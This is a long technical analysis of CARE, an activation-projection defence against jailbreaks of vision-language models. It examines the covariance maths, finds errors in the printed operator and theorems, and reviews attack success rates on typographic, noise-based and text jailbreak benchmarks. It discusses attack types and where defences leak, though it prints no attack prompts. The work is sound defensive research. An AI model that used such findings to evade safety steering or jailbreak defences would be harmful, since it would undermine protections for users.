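In machine learning, Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, compared a target data set with a background data set by subtracting their covariances. In one experiment, the target was 5,000 images of a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a photograph of grass, and the background was photographs of grass alone. Standard PCA mostly found variation in the grass. The contrastive version separated the 0s from the 1s. In CARE's notation, it takes the top eigenvectors of

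C_m − αC_b

The user has to choose α, and the result can depend on that choice. In the two-dimensional example above, axis 1 scores 5 − 4α and axis 2 scores 1 − 0.25α. With α = 1, the scores are 1 and 0.75, so axis 1 comes first. With α = 2, they are −3 and 0.5, so axis 2 comes first. The order changes at an α of about 1.07.

Golkar and colleagues replaced the subtraction with a ratio in 2022. de Oliveira and colleagues later showed why this helps when data are limited. They generated 1,000 samples in 100 dimensions for each of two conditions, and doubled the variance of two low-variance dimensions in each condition. Simple subtraction failed to find those dimensions because the random error in the high-variance dimensions was larger than the real difference. A suitable α corrected this, but they could identify the right value only because they knew which dimensions had changed. A ratio found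 the correct dimensions without needing α. Their ratio was (A − B)/(A + B), where A and B are the variances in the two conditions. This equals (λ − 1)/(λ + 1), so it ranks directions in the same order as λ. Their software also includes CARE's ratio, A/B, as a separate version.

### Differences between the means drop out

CARE centres each set on its own mean, which discards the distance between their means. Suppose that, along some direction, the benign activations are −1 and 1 and the malicious ones are 9 and 11. A threshold at 5 would separate them perfectly. But both sets have variance 1, so λ = 1, the same as for a direction in which the two sets are identical. Fisher's ratio would be 10²/1 = 100.

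The same holds in any number of dimensions. If an attack added the same vector to every activation, C_m would equal C_b, the matrix W C_m W would be the identity, and every λ would be 1. CARE could not rank any 256 directions above the rest. The difference of means, which simpler steering methods use, would equal the added vector. Arditi and colleagues showed that a difference-of-means vector can control refusal in text-only models, so CARE discards information known to matter for safety.

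This also affects how CARE weights the signs of harm. If a feature is 1 in a share p of the malicious activations and 0 in the rest, its variance is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 when half the activations have the feature, about 0.05 when 95% do, and 0 when all do. The most reliable sign of an attack can therefore have no effect on C_m.

Fu and colleagues put several types of attack into one malicious set, so differences between the types affect the decomposition. If FigStep's pictures of text produce activations in a different region from those of noisy photographs, the gap adds to the variance of the whole set. A direction along that gap may get a high λ even if it mainly distinguishes text from noise. Computing a separate covariance for each type of attack and averaging the results would show how many of the 256 directions depend on such gaps.

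Ignoring the means also helps CARE exclude differences between the two sets, such as length or format, as long as they are constant within each set. A difference of means would include them. CARE can also find patterns where the means don't differ at all. De Oliveira and colleagues give an example from biology, where the average gene activity of certain pancreatic cells was the same in people with and without type 2 diabetes. Discriminant analysis could not separate the two groups of cells, but their contrastive method found directions along which the cells from people with diabetes formed two distinct clusters.

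### Using the means and the covariances together

One remedy is to centre both sets on the same point, but the choice of point matters. In the example with activations at −1, 1, 9 and 11, the midpoint of the two means is 5. The average squared distance from it is 26 for each set, so the ratio is still 1. If both sets are centred on the benign mean, 0, the average squared distance is 1 for the benign set and 101 for the malicious set, so the ratio is 101 and the direction would rank very high.

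Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, combine the two kinds of information in another way, for text-only language models. They collect activations for many concepts and centre them all on the average of the concepts' means, μ_G. The scatter of one concept around that point is

S = Σ + δδᵀ

where Σ is the concept's own covariance and δ is the distance of its mean from μ_G. With many concepts, the common centre lies close to most of them and far from any unusual one. If one concept has its mean at 10 and nine others have theirs at 0, the centre is at 1. The squared distance is then 81 for the unusual concept and 1 for each of the others, so the difference no longer cancels as it did with two sets.

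The method subtracts a multiple of the other concepts' average scatter from the target concept's scatter and keeps the top eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. It then projects the difference in means, δ, onto the subspace spanned by those eigenvectors and uses the projection as a steering vector. The difference in means sets the basic direction, and the other concepts' scatter helps filter out what is irrelevant.

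To test the filter, Xenos and colleagues built training sets for ten concepts, with about 90% of each concept's examples drawn from a single topic. Without the filter, the steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 on balanced data to 0.306 on these sets. With the filter, it was 0.543 on these sets, 88% of the filtered method's score on balanced data. The unfiltered vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, compared with 0.071 after filtering. CARE's data could have a similar problem, because its attack pictures differ from COCO photographs in style as well as harmfulness.

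These experiments steered models towards topics, emotions, personality traits and truthful answers. They did not test refusal or images, so it is uncertain whether the same combination would make CARE safer. Fu and colleagues could find out by comparing their malicious subspace with the difference-of-means vector computed from the same activations. If that vector lay mostly outside the subspace, they could easily extend CARE by adding it as another direction.

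### Estimating the benign covariance

CARE's formula requires the inverse of C_b, which exists only if the benign activations vary in every direction. After centring, N activations can vary in at most N − 1 directions. A model with 3,584 dimensions therefore needs at least 3,585 benign activations. With fewer, some directions have zero benign variance, and any malicious variance along them makes the ratio infinite. Jackson, Carilli and Pachter (2026), in *The Rayleigh Quotient and Contrastive Principal Component Analysis II*, state the requirement as an assumption of the same method.

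There should be enough image tokens, because COCO's 2017 validation set, from which Fu and colleagues took their benign pictures, contains 5,000 photographs. Fifty photographs contributing 72 tokens each would give 3,600 activations, but tokens from one photograph resemble one another, so a reliable estimate would need far more than 50 photographs. Text tokens are scarcer because CARE keeps only one in eight. A 40-token prompt contributes five, so reaching the minimum would take at least 717 failed attacks of that length.

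Even when the inverse exists, the ratio can be misleading in directions where the benign variance is tiny. Suppose the two-dimensional example had a third axis with a benign variance of 0.0001 and a malicious variance of 0.01. Neither set varies much along it, but λ would be 100, far above the 4 for axis 2. The axis would take up one of the 256 places, though removing it would barely change any activation.

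Regularisation is the usual remedy. Golkar and colleagues replace C_b in the denominator with

(1 − β)I + βC_b

where I is the identity matrix and β is a number from 0 to 1. This gives every direction a minimum variance of 1 − β, so the ratio stays finite for any β below 1. With β = 0 the method becomes ordinary PCA of the malicious data, and with β = 1 it is CARE's formula. The choice of β decides which axis comes first in the example:

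| β | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 4 | 100 | Axis 3 |
| 0.9 | 1.35 | 3.08 | 0.10 | Axis 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.02 | Axis 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.01 | Axis 1 |

So regularisation brings back a parameter to choose. In tests on handwritten digits, Golkar and colleagues found that β worked over a much wider range of values than the subtraction method's α. They did not test language model activations.

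The software by de Oliveira and colleagues instead leaves out directions in which the data have effectively no variance. This could weaken a defence, because an attack might push activations in directions that ordinary inputs never use, and those would be among the most useful to remove. Dropping every direction without benign variance would lose them, whereas regularisation would keep them with a large but finite ratio.

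Random error is a further problem, because the method picks the largest of thousands of estimated ratios. If malicious and benign activations had the same covariance, every true λ would be 1. But with 7,168 independent activations in each set, twice the number of dimensions, the largest estimated λ would be about 14, according to random matrix theory. With 35,840 in each set, it would still be about 2.5. A high estimated ratio is therefore weak evidence on its own. Running the method on two halves of the benign activations would show how large the ratios become by chance.

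The paper and its supplement don't report how many activations were used or describe any regularisation. Anyone repeating the work would need to check how the code, which Fu and colleagues say they have released, inverts C_b. They report that a version of CARE labelled "random" gave almost no protection, which suggests that the learned directions contain information about attacks. This result doesn't show how many of the 256 directions are needed, or whether a better estimate would work with fewer.

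### Choosing the benign examples

The benign examples determine which variation counts as unusual. COCO consists of photographs, while many of the attack pictures contain written words. Suppose one direction has the value 1 for tokens that cover lettering and 0 for all others. If half of the malicious tokens and 2% of the benign tokens cover lettering, the variances are 0.25 and about 0.02, and λ is about 13. CARE could then treat lettering as malicious, and removing the direction might make the model worse at reading signs or documents. If the benign set also included menus, posters and screenshots, so that 20% of its tokens covered lettering, λ would fall to about 1.6.

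Abid and colleagues advise choosing a background that contains the variation one wants to discount. For CARE, that would mean harmless pictures in the same formats as the attacks, such as recipes written in the style of FigStep or photographs with random noise. De Oliveira and colleagues did this kind of matching when they compared photographs of happy and angry faces with neutral photographs of the same people. When α was too small, the main directions from the subtraction method reflected skin colour, which varied equally in both sets. The first direction from their ratio method separated happy faces from angry ones.

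The background data does not always have to match the target data closely. Abid and colleagues got similar results for their digits on grass when the background pictures showed bicycles or the sky. Jackson and colleagues could still distinguish tumour tissue from other tissue after replacing the patient's own background sample with an unmatched one. But both teams used the directions to display data, and an irrelevant direction does little harm in a display. CARE removes its directions from every activation it edits, so each mistaken direction may impair some of the model's abilities.

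Matching can be exact when the inputs stay the same. *Skin-Deep* (2026), a study of how fragile safety training is, uses contrastive PCA to compare a safety-trained model with its base model on the same mixture of prompts, so any difference between the covariances must come from the models. CARE could do something similar for perturbation attacks, because every noisy picture has a clean original. Comparing each pair would cancel most of the variation in picture content, leaving the effect of the noise.

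More variety in the comparison data also seems to help, up to a point. When Xenos and colleagues varied the number of other concepts in their comparison data, most of the gain came from the first five to ten, and the score was highest with 20 and lower with 50. Fu and colleagues found that adding 500 Flickr samples to the COCO photographs slightly improved general ability. But COCO's photographs also come from Flickr, so the larger set probably contained few of the harmless posters, screenshots and noisy pictures that would best match the attacks.

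## CARE: projecting activations during inference

Once CARE has learned its malicious directions, Fu and colleagues use them to edit activations while the model answers a question. The edit has four steps at each chosen layer:

1. Take the output h of the feed-forward block.
2. Remove the part of h that lies in the malicious subspace. CARE does this twice in parallel, once with the subspace learned from image tokens and once with the one learned from text tokens.
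3. Add a term based on benign activations to each result.
4. Average the two results, using weights that depend on how much each correction changed h, and pass the average on to the rest of the model.

For each subspace, the second and third steps are

P = I − UUᵀ

h′ = Ph + β(I − P)h_benign

where the columns of U are the 256 malicious directions and β is a number that sets the size of the benign term. Fu and colleagues describe h only as the feed-forward activation for the current prompt, which leaves open whether they also edit the tokens that the model writes in its answer.

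The calculation takes little compute because h − U(Uᵀh) gives the same result as multiplying h by P. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it requires about 1.8 million multiplications per token for each subspace, compared with about 200 million for the feed-forward block.

However, the edit changes only the feed-forward output, so the running vector still contains whatever attention and earlier layers put there. Suppose the malicious direction is vertical, the running vector is (1, 2) and the feed-forward output is (3, 2). Removing the vertical part of the output gives (3, 0), and adding this to the running vector gives (4, 2). The feed-forward block no longer adds to the malicious component, but the 2 already in the running vector remains. Even a perfect projection would therefore not guarantee that the activation leaving the layer has no malicious component.

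### Testing the operator

P is an orthogonal projection only if the columns of U are orthonormal (of length one and at right angles to each other), or UᵀU = I. CARE's columns satisfy UᵀC_bU = I instead, so P is generally not a projection unless C_b is the identity matrix.

The earlier two-dimensional example had C_b = diag(4, 0.25) and the malicious direction u = (0, 2). The formula gives

P = I − uuᵀ = diag(1, 1 − 4) = diag(1, −3)

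The operator P should delete the vertical component but instead multiplies it by −3, so an activation of (3, 2) becomes (3, −6) rather than (3, 0). Applying P again gives (3, 18), whereas applying a projection a second time has no further effect.

For a single direction, the formula multiplies the component along it by 1 − 1/v, where v is the benign variance along that direction, measured with a vector of length one:

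| Benign variance v | Multiplier | Effect on the component |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | Almost unchanged |
| 1 | 0 | Deleted |
| 0.5 | −1 | Reversed |
| 0.25 | −3 | Reversed and tripled |
| 0.01 | −99 | Reversed and multiplied by 99 |

The result depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation in the example doubled, the benign variance would rise from 0.25 to 1 and P would delete the vertical component exactly. A true projection deletes the same component at any scale. CARE also tends to choose directions with little benign variance, where the formula can overshoot most.

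Scaling each column of U to length one would not be enough. The solutions (1, 0) and (1, 1) from an earlier example are not at right angles, but they span the plane, so removing both should turn every activation into (0, 0). With both scaled to length one, I − UUᵀ instead turns (2, 0) into (−1, −1).

### Two repairs

The simplest repair is to replace the columns of U with an orthonormal set Q that spans the same subspace, and then use

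P = I − QQᵀ

A standard calculation called QR decomposition produces Q. *OrthoEraser* (2026), on a method for erasing concepts from models, uses this calculation and proves that QQᵀ equals U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀ, the general formula for projecting onto the span of columns that are not orthonormal. *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (2024) gives the same formula as an alternative to making the columns orthonormal first. This orthogonal repair fits Fu and colleagues' description of CARE as projecting activations onto the orthogonal complement of the malicious subspace.

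The other repair keeps U as it is and uses the benign covariance again:

P = I − C_bUUᵀ

Squaring C_bUUᵀ gives C_bU(UᵀC_bU)Uᵀ. Since UᵀC_bU = I, this equals C_bUUᵀ, so P is a projection. Applying P is equivalent to whitening the activation, removing its components along the 256 eigenvectors, which are orthonormal in the whitened space, and then undoing the whitening. CARE's printed formula maps the directions back to the original space but doesn't adjust the projection to match.

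This second operator is an oblique projection. An orthogonal projection moves a vector onto a subspace at right angles to that subspace, while an oblique projection moves it parallel to another chosen subspace. As *NObSP* (2026) explains, any vector in that other subspace is mapped to zero, even if its orthogonal projection would not be zero.

In the diagonal example, both repairs give diag(1, 0) and turn (3, 2) into (3, 0). They differ when the benign activations are correlated. Suppose

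C_b = [[2, 1], [1, 1]],  C_m = [[5, 4], [4, 4]]

The top malicious direction is u = (0, 1), with λ = 4, because C_m u = (4, 4) and C_b u = (1, 1). This u already has length one, so the orthogonal repair just deletes the second number. For the activation h = (1, 1), it gives

h − u(uᵀh) = (1, 1) − (0, 1) = (1, 0)

The oblique repair gives

h − C_b u(uᵀh) = (1, 1) − (1, 1) = (0, 0)

The second number is 0 in both results, but the activation moves straight down in one case and along the diagonal in the other.

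### Reading a signal and removing it

The example shows why a direction that is good for detecting a signal may not be the direction in which the signal moves the activations. The benign covariance is what two independent sources of ordinary variation would produce, one along (1, 0) and one along (1, 1), each with variance 1. In the malicious data, the source along (1, 1) has variance 4. The source along (1, 0) never affects the second coordinate, so reading only that coordinate measures the source along (1, 1) without interference. That is why u is (0, 1), although the extra malicious variation lies along (1, 1).

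Researchers who study electrical signals from the brain make the same distinction. Cohen (2021), in *A tutorial on generalized eigendecomposition for denoising, contrast enhancement, and dimension reduction*, calls the eigenvectors spatial filters, meaning sets of weights for combining readings from many electrodes. *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* warns that these weights are hard to interpret because they may reflect noise that the filter has to cancel as well as the activity of interest. A source's pattern shows how it appears across the electrodes. *Enhancing oscillations in intracranial electrophysiological recordings with data-driven spatial filters* computes patterns by multiplying the filters by a covariance matrix and scaling the result so that patterns and filters multiply to the identity.

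In CARE's notation, the filters are the columns of U and the patterns are the columns of C_bU. Because UᵀC_bU = I, the patterns need no rescaling. Using C_m instead of C_b would change only the patterns' lengths, because C_m u = λC_b u. The oblique repair uses each filter to measure how much of its signal is present, then subtracts that amount of the corresponding pattern.

The repairs also have different effects on the two sets of activations:

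| | Before | Orthogonal repair | Oblique repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation h | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Total benign variance | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total malicious variance | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Largest malicious-to-benign ratio | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

After the orthogonal repair, the malicious activations still vary 2.5 times as much as the benign ones along the horizontal axis, so a later layer could pick up some of the attack's signal there. The oblique repair makes the two covariances equal, but deletes two-thirds of the benign variance instead of one-third. It can also lengthen an activation, which an orthogonal projection never does. For example, it turns (1, −1) into (2, 0).

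The oblique repair is the better choice if malicious activations consist of ordinary variation plus an independent harmful signal. The orthogonal repair makes the smallest change that brings every filter reading to zero, so it seems the safer default when the benign examples are poorly matched, as CARE's COCO photographs are. Only an experiment could show which repair preserves more ability for a given reduction in ASR.

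An oblique projection can also protect chosen information. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), the projection deletes directions linked to an unwanted concept and leaves directions linked to the task unchanged. A version of CARE could use the same idea to protect, say, the directions a model needs to read signs and documents. This would work only if those directions were distinct from the malicious ones it deletes.

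### The benign term and the strength of 4.5

If P is a true projection, I − P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the malicious subspace. The term β(I − P)h_benign therefore replaces the deleted part with β times the corresponding part of a benign activation. Fu and colleagues don't define h_benign, but the mean of the benign activations at that layer would be a natural choice.

The benign term is useful because CARE subtracts the means when computing its covariances, but does not subtract a mean from h during inference. Deleting a component sets it to zero, which may not be a normal value. Suppose benign activations in the diagonal example have a mean of 1 along the vertical axis, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The attack (3, 2) lies two standard deviations above that mean. The orthogonal repair alone gives (3, 0), which is two standard deviations below it. With β = 1, the benign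 term brings the activation to (3, 1), which is at the mean.

After this step, every input has the same value in the malicious subspace, whether harmful or harmless. This avoids leaving an unnatural value of zero, but it doesn't restore a harmless input's original value. For example, if a deleted direction helped the model recognise lettering, a page of text and a blank wall would now have the same value along it.

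Fu and colleagues say in their supplement that they set the "projection strength" to 4.5, but they don't say which symbol this refers to. The only adjustable multiplier in the printed equations is β. Setting β = 4.5 in the example would give (3, 4.5), which is seven standard deviations above the benign mean and much further from it than the original attack. If the benign mean were close to zero along the malicious directions, the result would be less extreme, but the term that β multiplies would then have little effect at any strength.

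A "projection strength" could also mean a multiplier on the part removed:

h′ = h − 4.5QQᵀh

This would multiply the component in the malicious subspace by −3.5 and turn (3, 2) into (3, −7). Reversing a component can make sense for a difference-of-means vector, where one end stands for refusal and the other for compliance. CARE's directions have no such ends, because they are chosen for their large spread, and attacks can lie on both sides of the centre. Multiplying the components along these directions by −3.5 would make the attacks 3.5 times as spread out.

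CARE edits only the feed-forward output, so a strength above 1 might help by reversing the output's malicious component, which could then cancel some of the malicious component already in the running vector. In the earlier example, with a running vector of (1, 2) and an output of (3, 2), a strength of 2 would change the output to (3, −2) and bring the total to (4, 0). But this depends on the two components having the same sign and similar sizes. Fu and colleagues say that a strength of 4.5 balances safety with general ability, but they don't report results for other values, so it's hard to tell whether cancellation plays any part.

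### Fusing the image and text corrections

CARE passes the same activation h through both corrections, which produces h′_vis from the image subspace and h′_txt from the text subspace. It then combines them:

h′ = w·h′_vis + (1 − w)·h′_txt

Fu and colleagues print the weight as

w = ‖h′_vis − h_txt‖ / (‖h′_vis − h‖ + ‖h′_txt − h‖)

The denominator adds up the sizes of the two corrections. The numerator contains h_txt, which they never define. In their proof, they use a different formula:

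w = A / (A + B)

Here A = ‖h′_vis − h‖ is the size of the image correction and B = ‖h′_txt − h‖ is the size of the text correction. This rule gives the larger correction a larger weight, which matches the paper's explanation, so h_txt is probably a misprint for h.

The rule in the proof always gives a weight between 0 and 1, provided that at least one correction changes h, but someone who implements the printed formula could get a weight outside that range. For example, if A = 3, B = 1 and h_txt were a separate text activation at a distance of 8 from h′_vis, w would be 2. The text correction would then have a weight of −1, so CARE would subtract it.

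Even the rule in the proof partly restores what the projections removed. Suppose the image subspace is the vertical axis, the text subspace is the horizontal axis, and h = (1, 3). Leaving out the benign term, the two corrections are:

- h′_vis = (1, 0), so A = 3
- h′_txt = (0, 3), so B = 1

The weight is 3/4, so the result is 0.75 × (1, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 3) = (0.75, 0.75). The image correction removed the vertical component, but the average restores a quarter of it from the text correction. The average also keeps three-quarters of the horizontal component, which the text correction removed. If the two components had been equal, the average would have kept half of each.

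This happens because each corrected activation still contains the other subspace's malicious component. The problem disappears if the two subspaces are identical and is worst if they are at right angles. CARE could avoid this by finding one orthonormal set that spans both subspaces and removing the activation's component in that span, which would give (0, 0) here. That would remove up to 512 directions from each activation instead of 256, so it might reduce general ability more. Fu and colleagues don't report how much their two subspaces overlap or test this alternative.

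They do offer a theorem that the weight is optimal. It claims that w minimises

wA² + (1 − w)B²

This expression is linear in w, so its minimum is at one end of the range, where all the weight goes to the smaller correction. With A = 3 and B = 1, the expression equals 1 + 8w, which is lowest at w = 0. Equal weights give 5, while the proportional rule, with w = 0.75, gives 7. The proportional rule never does better than equal weights on this measure.

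Fu and colleagues note in their proof that the derivative does not depend on w. They then adopt the proportional rule as a principle and include it in the theorem as a constraint, which leaves nothing to minimise. They also compare the rule to inverse-variance weighting, which combines noisy estimates by giving less weight to the noisier ones, but that method offers no reason to give more weight to a larger correction. The rule may still be a reasonable heuristic if a large correction indicates where the attack is, but it needs experimental support.

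### The suppression bound

Another theorem in the supplement is meant to guarantee that the projection suppresses malicious components. It measures the squared size of a vector x as xᵀC_m x, which gives more weight to directions where malicious activations vary a lot. Writing this as ‖x‖²_m, and the benign mean as μ_b, the claim is

‖h′ − μ_b‖²_m ≤ (1 − λ_k)‖h − μ_b‖²_m

where λ_k is the smallest eigenvalue among the directions that CARE removes.

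The bound fails when λ_k is greater than 1, because the right-hand side is then negative for any activation at a non-zero distance from the mean, while the left-hand side can never be negative. These cases matter most because CARE looks for such eigenvalues.

In the diagonal example, with C_m = diag(5, 1), a benign mean of zero and λ = 4, the attack (3, 2) has a squared size of 5 × 9 + 1 × 4 = 49. Under the theorem, the corrected value would have to be at most −147. The orthogonal repair reduces the squared size to 45, but the operator as printed increases it to 81, when the theorem requires a reduction.

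The bound also fails for eigenvalues between 0 and 1. The activation (3, 0) contains nothing to remove, so its squared size stays at 45. With λ_k = 0.5, the theorem would require it to fall to 22.5 or less.

The proof has two faulty steps. When Fu and colleagues expand (I − UUᵀ)C_m(I − UUᵀ), they simplify the cross terms in a way that does not hold for these directions in general. They later replace the sum of the squared readings (uᵢᵀh)² with ‖h‖²_m. This would be valid only if the sum were at least as large as ‖h‖²_m, but the sum is zero for any activation with no malicious component.

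Measuring distance relative to the spread of the benign activations, as hᵀC_b⁻¹h, would give a correct guarantee for the oblique repair. The repair reduces this distance by exactly the sum of the squared readings. If the benign and malicious activations are each centred on their own mean, the average distance over the malicious activations falls from the sum of all the eigenvalues to the sum of those that CARE leaves in place. In the example with correlated activations, the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, so the average falls from 5 to 1. This guarantee would apply to the activations that CARE learned from, but it would not show that new attacks behave the same way or that the model refuses them.

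### Repeating the edit

The supplement also claims that applying the edit repeatedly makes an activation settle at a point outside the malicious subspace. With a true projection, the activation does settle, and it does so after one step. But the point it reaches is

h* = h_⊥ + β(I − P)h_benign

where h_⊥ is the part of the original activation outside the malicious subspace. The benign term lies inside that subspace, so h* is outside it only if this term is zero. The claim about where the activation ends up therefore contradicts the formula for the edit.

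If the operator as printed is applied repeatedly to the same activation, the activation may never converge. In the diagonal example without a benign term, a vertical component of 2 becomes −6, then 18, then −54. This would not necessarily happen in use, because CARE edits a different feed-forward output at each layer.

### Results without the guarantees

Fu and colleagues conclude that CARE "provably reduces malicious variance while preserving benign performance". Their proofs don't establish that it reduces malicious variance, and none of their theorems addresses performance on ordinary questions.

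Fu and colleagues got their results by running edited models on attacks and on ordinary questions, so an error in a theorem doesn't change those results. The experiments can show that the code they ran reduces the ASR, but not that it does so by projecting activations onto a safety subspace as the equations describe.

The code may differ from the printed formula. If many of the 256 directions had a benign variance near 0.01, P would reverse those components and multiply them by about 99, which would probably ruin the model's answers. Yet CARE keeps most of the models' general ability. The code may make the directions orthonormal, although neither the paper nor its supplement mentions this step. Alternatively, the variances may be close enough to 1 for the formula to do little damage.

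Someone reproducing CARE could check the released code to see whether UᵀU = I, where the value 4.5 enters, and which fusion weight the code computes. Different choices would produce different defences, and the published ASRs apply only to the one Fu and colleagues ran.

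## CARE: effects on unsafe answers and general ability

Fu and colleagues tested CARE on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B, using the HarmBench classifier to judge the answers. They compared it with five other defences. Three of them are fairly simple:

- JailGuard makes altered copies of an input and compares the model's answers to them. Answers to attacks tend to vary more than answers to ordinary questions, so a large difference suggests an attack.
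- Refusal Pairs adds a difference-of-means vector, computed from examples of refusing and complying, to the activations for every input.
- CAST adds a similar vector, but only when a separate check detects a harmful request.

The other two methods are more elaborate. *Activation Steering Meets Preference Optimization* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPO-VLM, which combines several difference-of-means vectors and refines the result with reinforcement learning that rewards answers that are non-toxic and match the image. *Steering Away from Harm* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2024) introduced ASTRA, which learns a steering vector from noisy images and subtracts it mainly from activations that already point in its direction.

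The table gives each defence's ASR in per cent. The noise columns are averages over eight perturbation attacks, covering the toxicity and jailbreak settings at four noise limits each.

| Defence | Qwen, JailBreakV | Qwen, MM-SafetyBench | Qwen, noise | LLaVA, JailBreakV | LLaVA, MM-SafetyBench | LLaVA, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.00 | 36.29 | 65.7 | 45.71 | 36.48 | 62.5 |
| JailGuard | 9.47 | 20.83 | 30.4 | 18.46 | 30.17 | 38.5 |
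| Refusal Pairs | 18.85 | 30.31 | 41.9 | 32.81 | 32.13 | 55.2 |
| CAST | 15.68 | 18.81 | 25.4 | 25.03 | 27.83 | 46.4 |
| SPO-VLM | 11.12 | 19.63 | 11.5 | 10.37 | 16.26 | 20.0 |
| ASTRA | 12.30 | 15.57 | 8.8 | 11.98 | 15.37 | 17.4 |
| CARE | 6.55 | 8.72 | 7.4 | 7.03 | 9.13 | 12.8 |

### Results on the two benchmarks

CARE has the lowest attack success rate (ASR) on both benchmarks for both models. On MM-SafetyBench, it cuts the undefended rate by about three-quarters, and no other defence in the table gets below 15%. The margins are smaller on JailBreakV, where the next-lowest rate for Qwen is JailGuard's 9.47%. Wang and colleagues report that JailGuard needs nine responses to each question.

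The rival methods might do better when other teams run them. *VLMShield* (2026) reports an ASR of 2.14% for ASTRA on JailBreakV with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while the table above gives 12.30% for ASTRA and 6.55% for CARE. The two teams may have used different samples and judges, so the lower figure doesn't show that ASTRA is the better defence. But the two ASTRA figures differ by more than ASTRA and CARE do in the table, so the ranking on JailBreakV is uncertain.

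ASTRA may also have been at a disadvantage on these benchmarks. Wang and colleagues built its steering vectors from noisy images, while CARE's malicious examples included other JailBreakV images and FigStep's pictures of written instructions, which resemble some of the benchmark's attacks.

Fu and colleagues break down the MM-SafetyBench results for Qwen by scenario and type of input. If the values in their charts follow the order of the labels, the average ASR with CARE is 3.5% for generated scenes, about 8% for scenes with words underneath, about 10% for images of words alone and about 13% for text-only questions, so CARE protects least well when there is no image. In the physical harm scenario, it cuts the ASR from 33% to 2.8% for generated scenes, but only from 31% to 16.7% for text-only questions. The highest ASR with CARE is 23.8%, for text-only questions about economic harm.

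These charts cover eight of the benchmark's 13 scenarios. They leave out the scenarios where a missing disclaimer can count as an unsafe answer, such as financial advice. Their average is 8.6%, close to the overall figure of 8.72%, so the overall figure may cover only these eight scenarios. That would make it a better measure of jailbreaks than an average over all 13.

### Results on noisy images

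For the perturbation attacks, Fu and colleagues used projected gradient descent to add noise to 110 COCO photographs. They optimised the noise to draw out answers to 831 harmful instructions in the jailbreak setting, and used 66 toxic queries in the toxicity setting.

CARE has the lowest rate in all eight LLaVA tests and in all four jailbreak tests on Qwen. In the toxicity setting on Qwen, another method does better in three of the four tests:

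| Noise limit | SPO-VLM | ASTRA | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 10.67 | 13.32 | 14.13 |
| 32/255 | 15.53 | 7.13 | 5.54 |
| 64/255 | 17.06 | 3.38 | 4.60 |
| No limit | 3.26 | 1.53 | 2.37 |

ASTRA averages 6.3% over these four tests, slightly below CARE's 6.7%. In the jailbreak setting, CARE averages 8.2% and ASTRA 11.2%, but CARE leads by only 0.7 and 1.1 percentage points at the two smallest noise limits. Fu and colleagues don't say how many prompts they used in each test, but Wang and colleagues, whose set-up they largely follow, used 110. With that many prompts and an ASR of about 6%, the standard error is more than two points, so leads this small could easily be due to chance.

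The toxicity results may be average toxicity scores rather than ASRs. Wang and colleagues measured toxicity with Detoxify, a classifier that scores each answer from 0 to 1, and reported the average as a percentage. Fu and colleagues name ASR as their main metric and don't mention Detoxify, but their ASTRA results for Qwen2.5-VL, including those for toxicity, are all within 2.2 points of what Wang and colleagues got for the older Qwen2-VL. Fu and colleagues therefore probably used the same measure. If so, CARE's 4.60% at 64/255 means an average toxicity score of 0.046, rather than harmful answers to 4.6% of the prompts.

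The undefended model's scores without noise also differ greatly between the two settings. When Wang and colleagues gave the undefended Qwen2-VL clean pictures, its toxicity score was already 38.52%, and noise raised it to between 50% and 56%. In the jailbreak setting, clean pictures led to no harmful answers, and noise raised the ASR to between 67% and 76%. If Qwen2.5-VL behaves similarly, CARE does more than cancel the effect of the noise in the toxicity setting, because it makes answers much less toxic than they would be with clean pictures. In the jailbreak setting, it cancels most of the effect but not all.

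### Using one subspace at a time

To find out whether CARE needs both its image subspace and its text subspace, Fu and colleagues ran versions with only one of them, and a control version with random directions. These are the ASRs for Qwen, with noise limited to 64/255:

| Version | JailBreakV | MM-SafetyBench | Noise, toxicity | Noise, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.00 | 36.29 | 61.11 | 73.18 |
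| Random directions | 22.30 | 36.10 | 64.35 | 73.10 |
| Text subspace only | 10.71 | 26.73 | 46.13 | 30.17 |
| Image subspace only | 14.30 | 17.46 | 15.51 | 27.45 |
| Both subspaces | 6.55 | 8.72 | 4.60 | 10.68 |

The text subspace is more useful on JailBreakV, where most attacks are text jailbreaks with a picture attached. The image subspace is more useful on MM-SafetyBench, where the picture contains the harmful part of the request, and much more useful against noise in the toxicity setting. The pattern is the same for LLaVA.

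With jailbreak noise, the text subspace alone cuts the ASR from 73.18% to 30.17%, almost as much as the image subspace does. This result is less expected because the attack works through the image. One possible reason is that the typed instruction is itself harmful, so the text subspace could suppress the model's response to it without counteracting the noise.

The full method does better than either subspace alone on all four tests. This is somewhat surprising because CARE averages the two corrected activations, so each can restore part of what the other removed. Two partial corrections may work better than one complete correction. The unexplained "projection strength" of 4.5 could also contribute. If it multiplies the component that CARE removes, and the subspaces are at right angles, an equal average would still remove 2.25 times each component. Averaging would then reduce an excessive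 correction without making it incomplete.

### What the random directions establish

Random directions change the ASR by at most 3.3 percentage points in either model, and raise it in half of the eight tests. So CARE's effect can't come merely from disturbing the chosen layers, because random directions would then have worked too. Wang and colleagues found the same with ASTRA. When they replaced its steering vector with random noise, the ASR in the jailbreak setting stayed within about three points of the undefended rate.

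The random-direction control does not show that the learned directions represent harm. Many of the attacks contain lettering or image noise, so a direction that represented either would also do better than a random one. The control also does not show that generalised eigen-decomposition is a good way to choose directions. Showing that would require a comparison with simpler choices, such as the main directions of variation in the malicious activations or a difference of means computed from the same examples.

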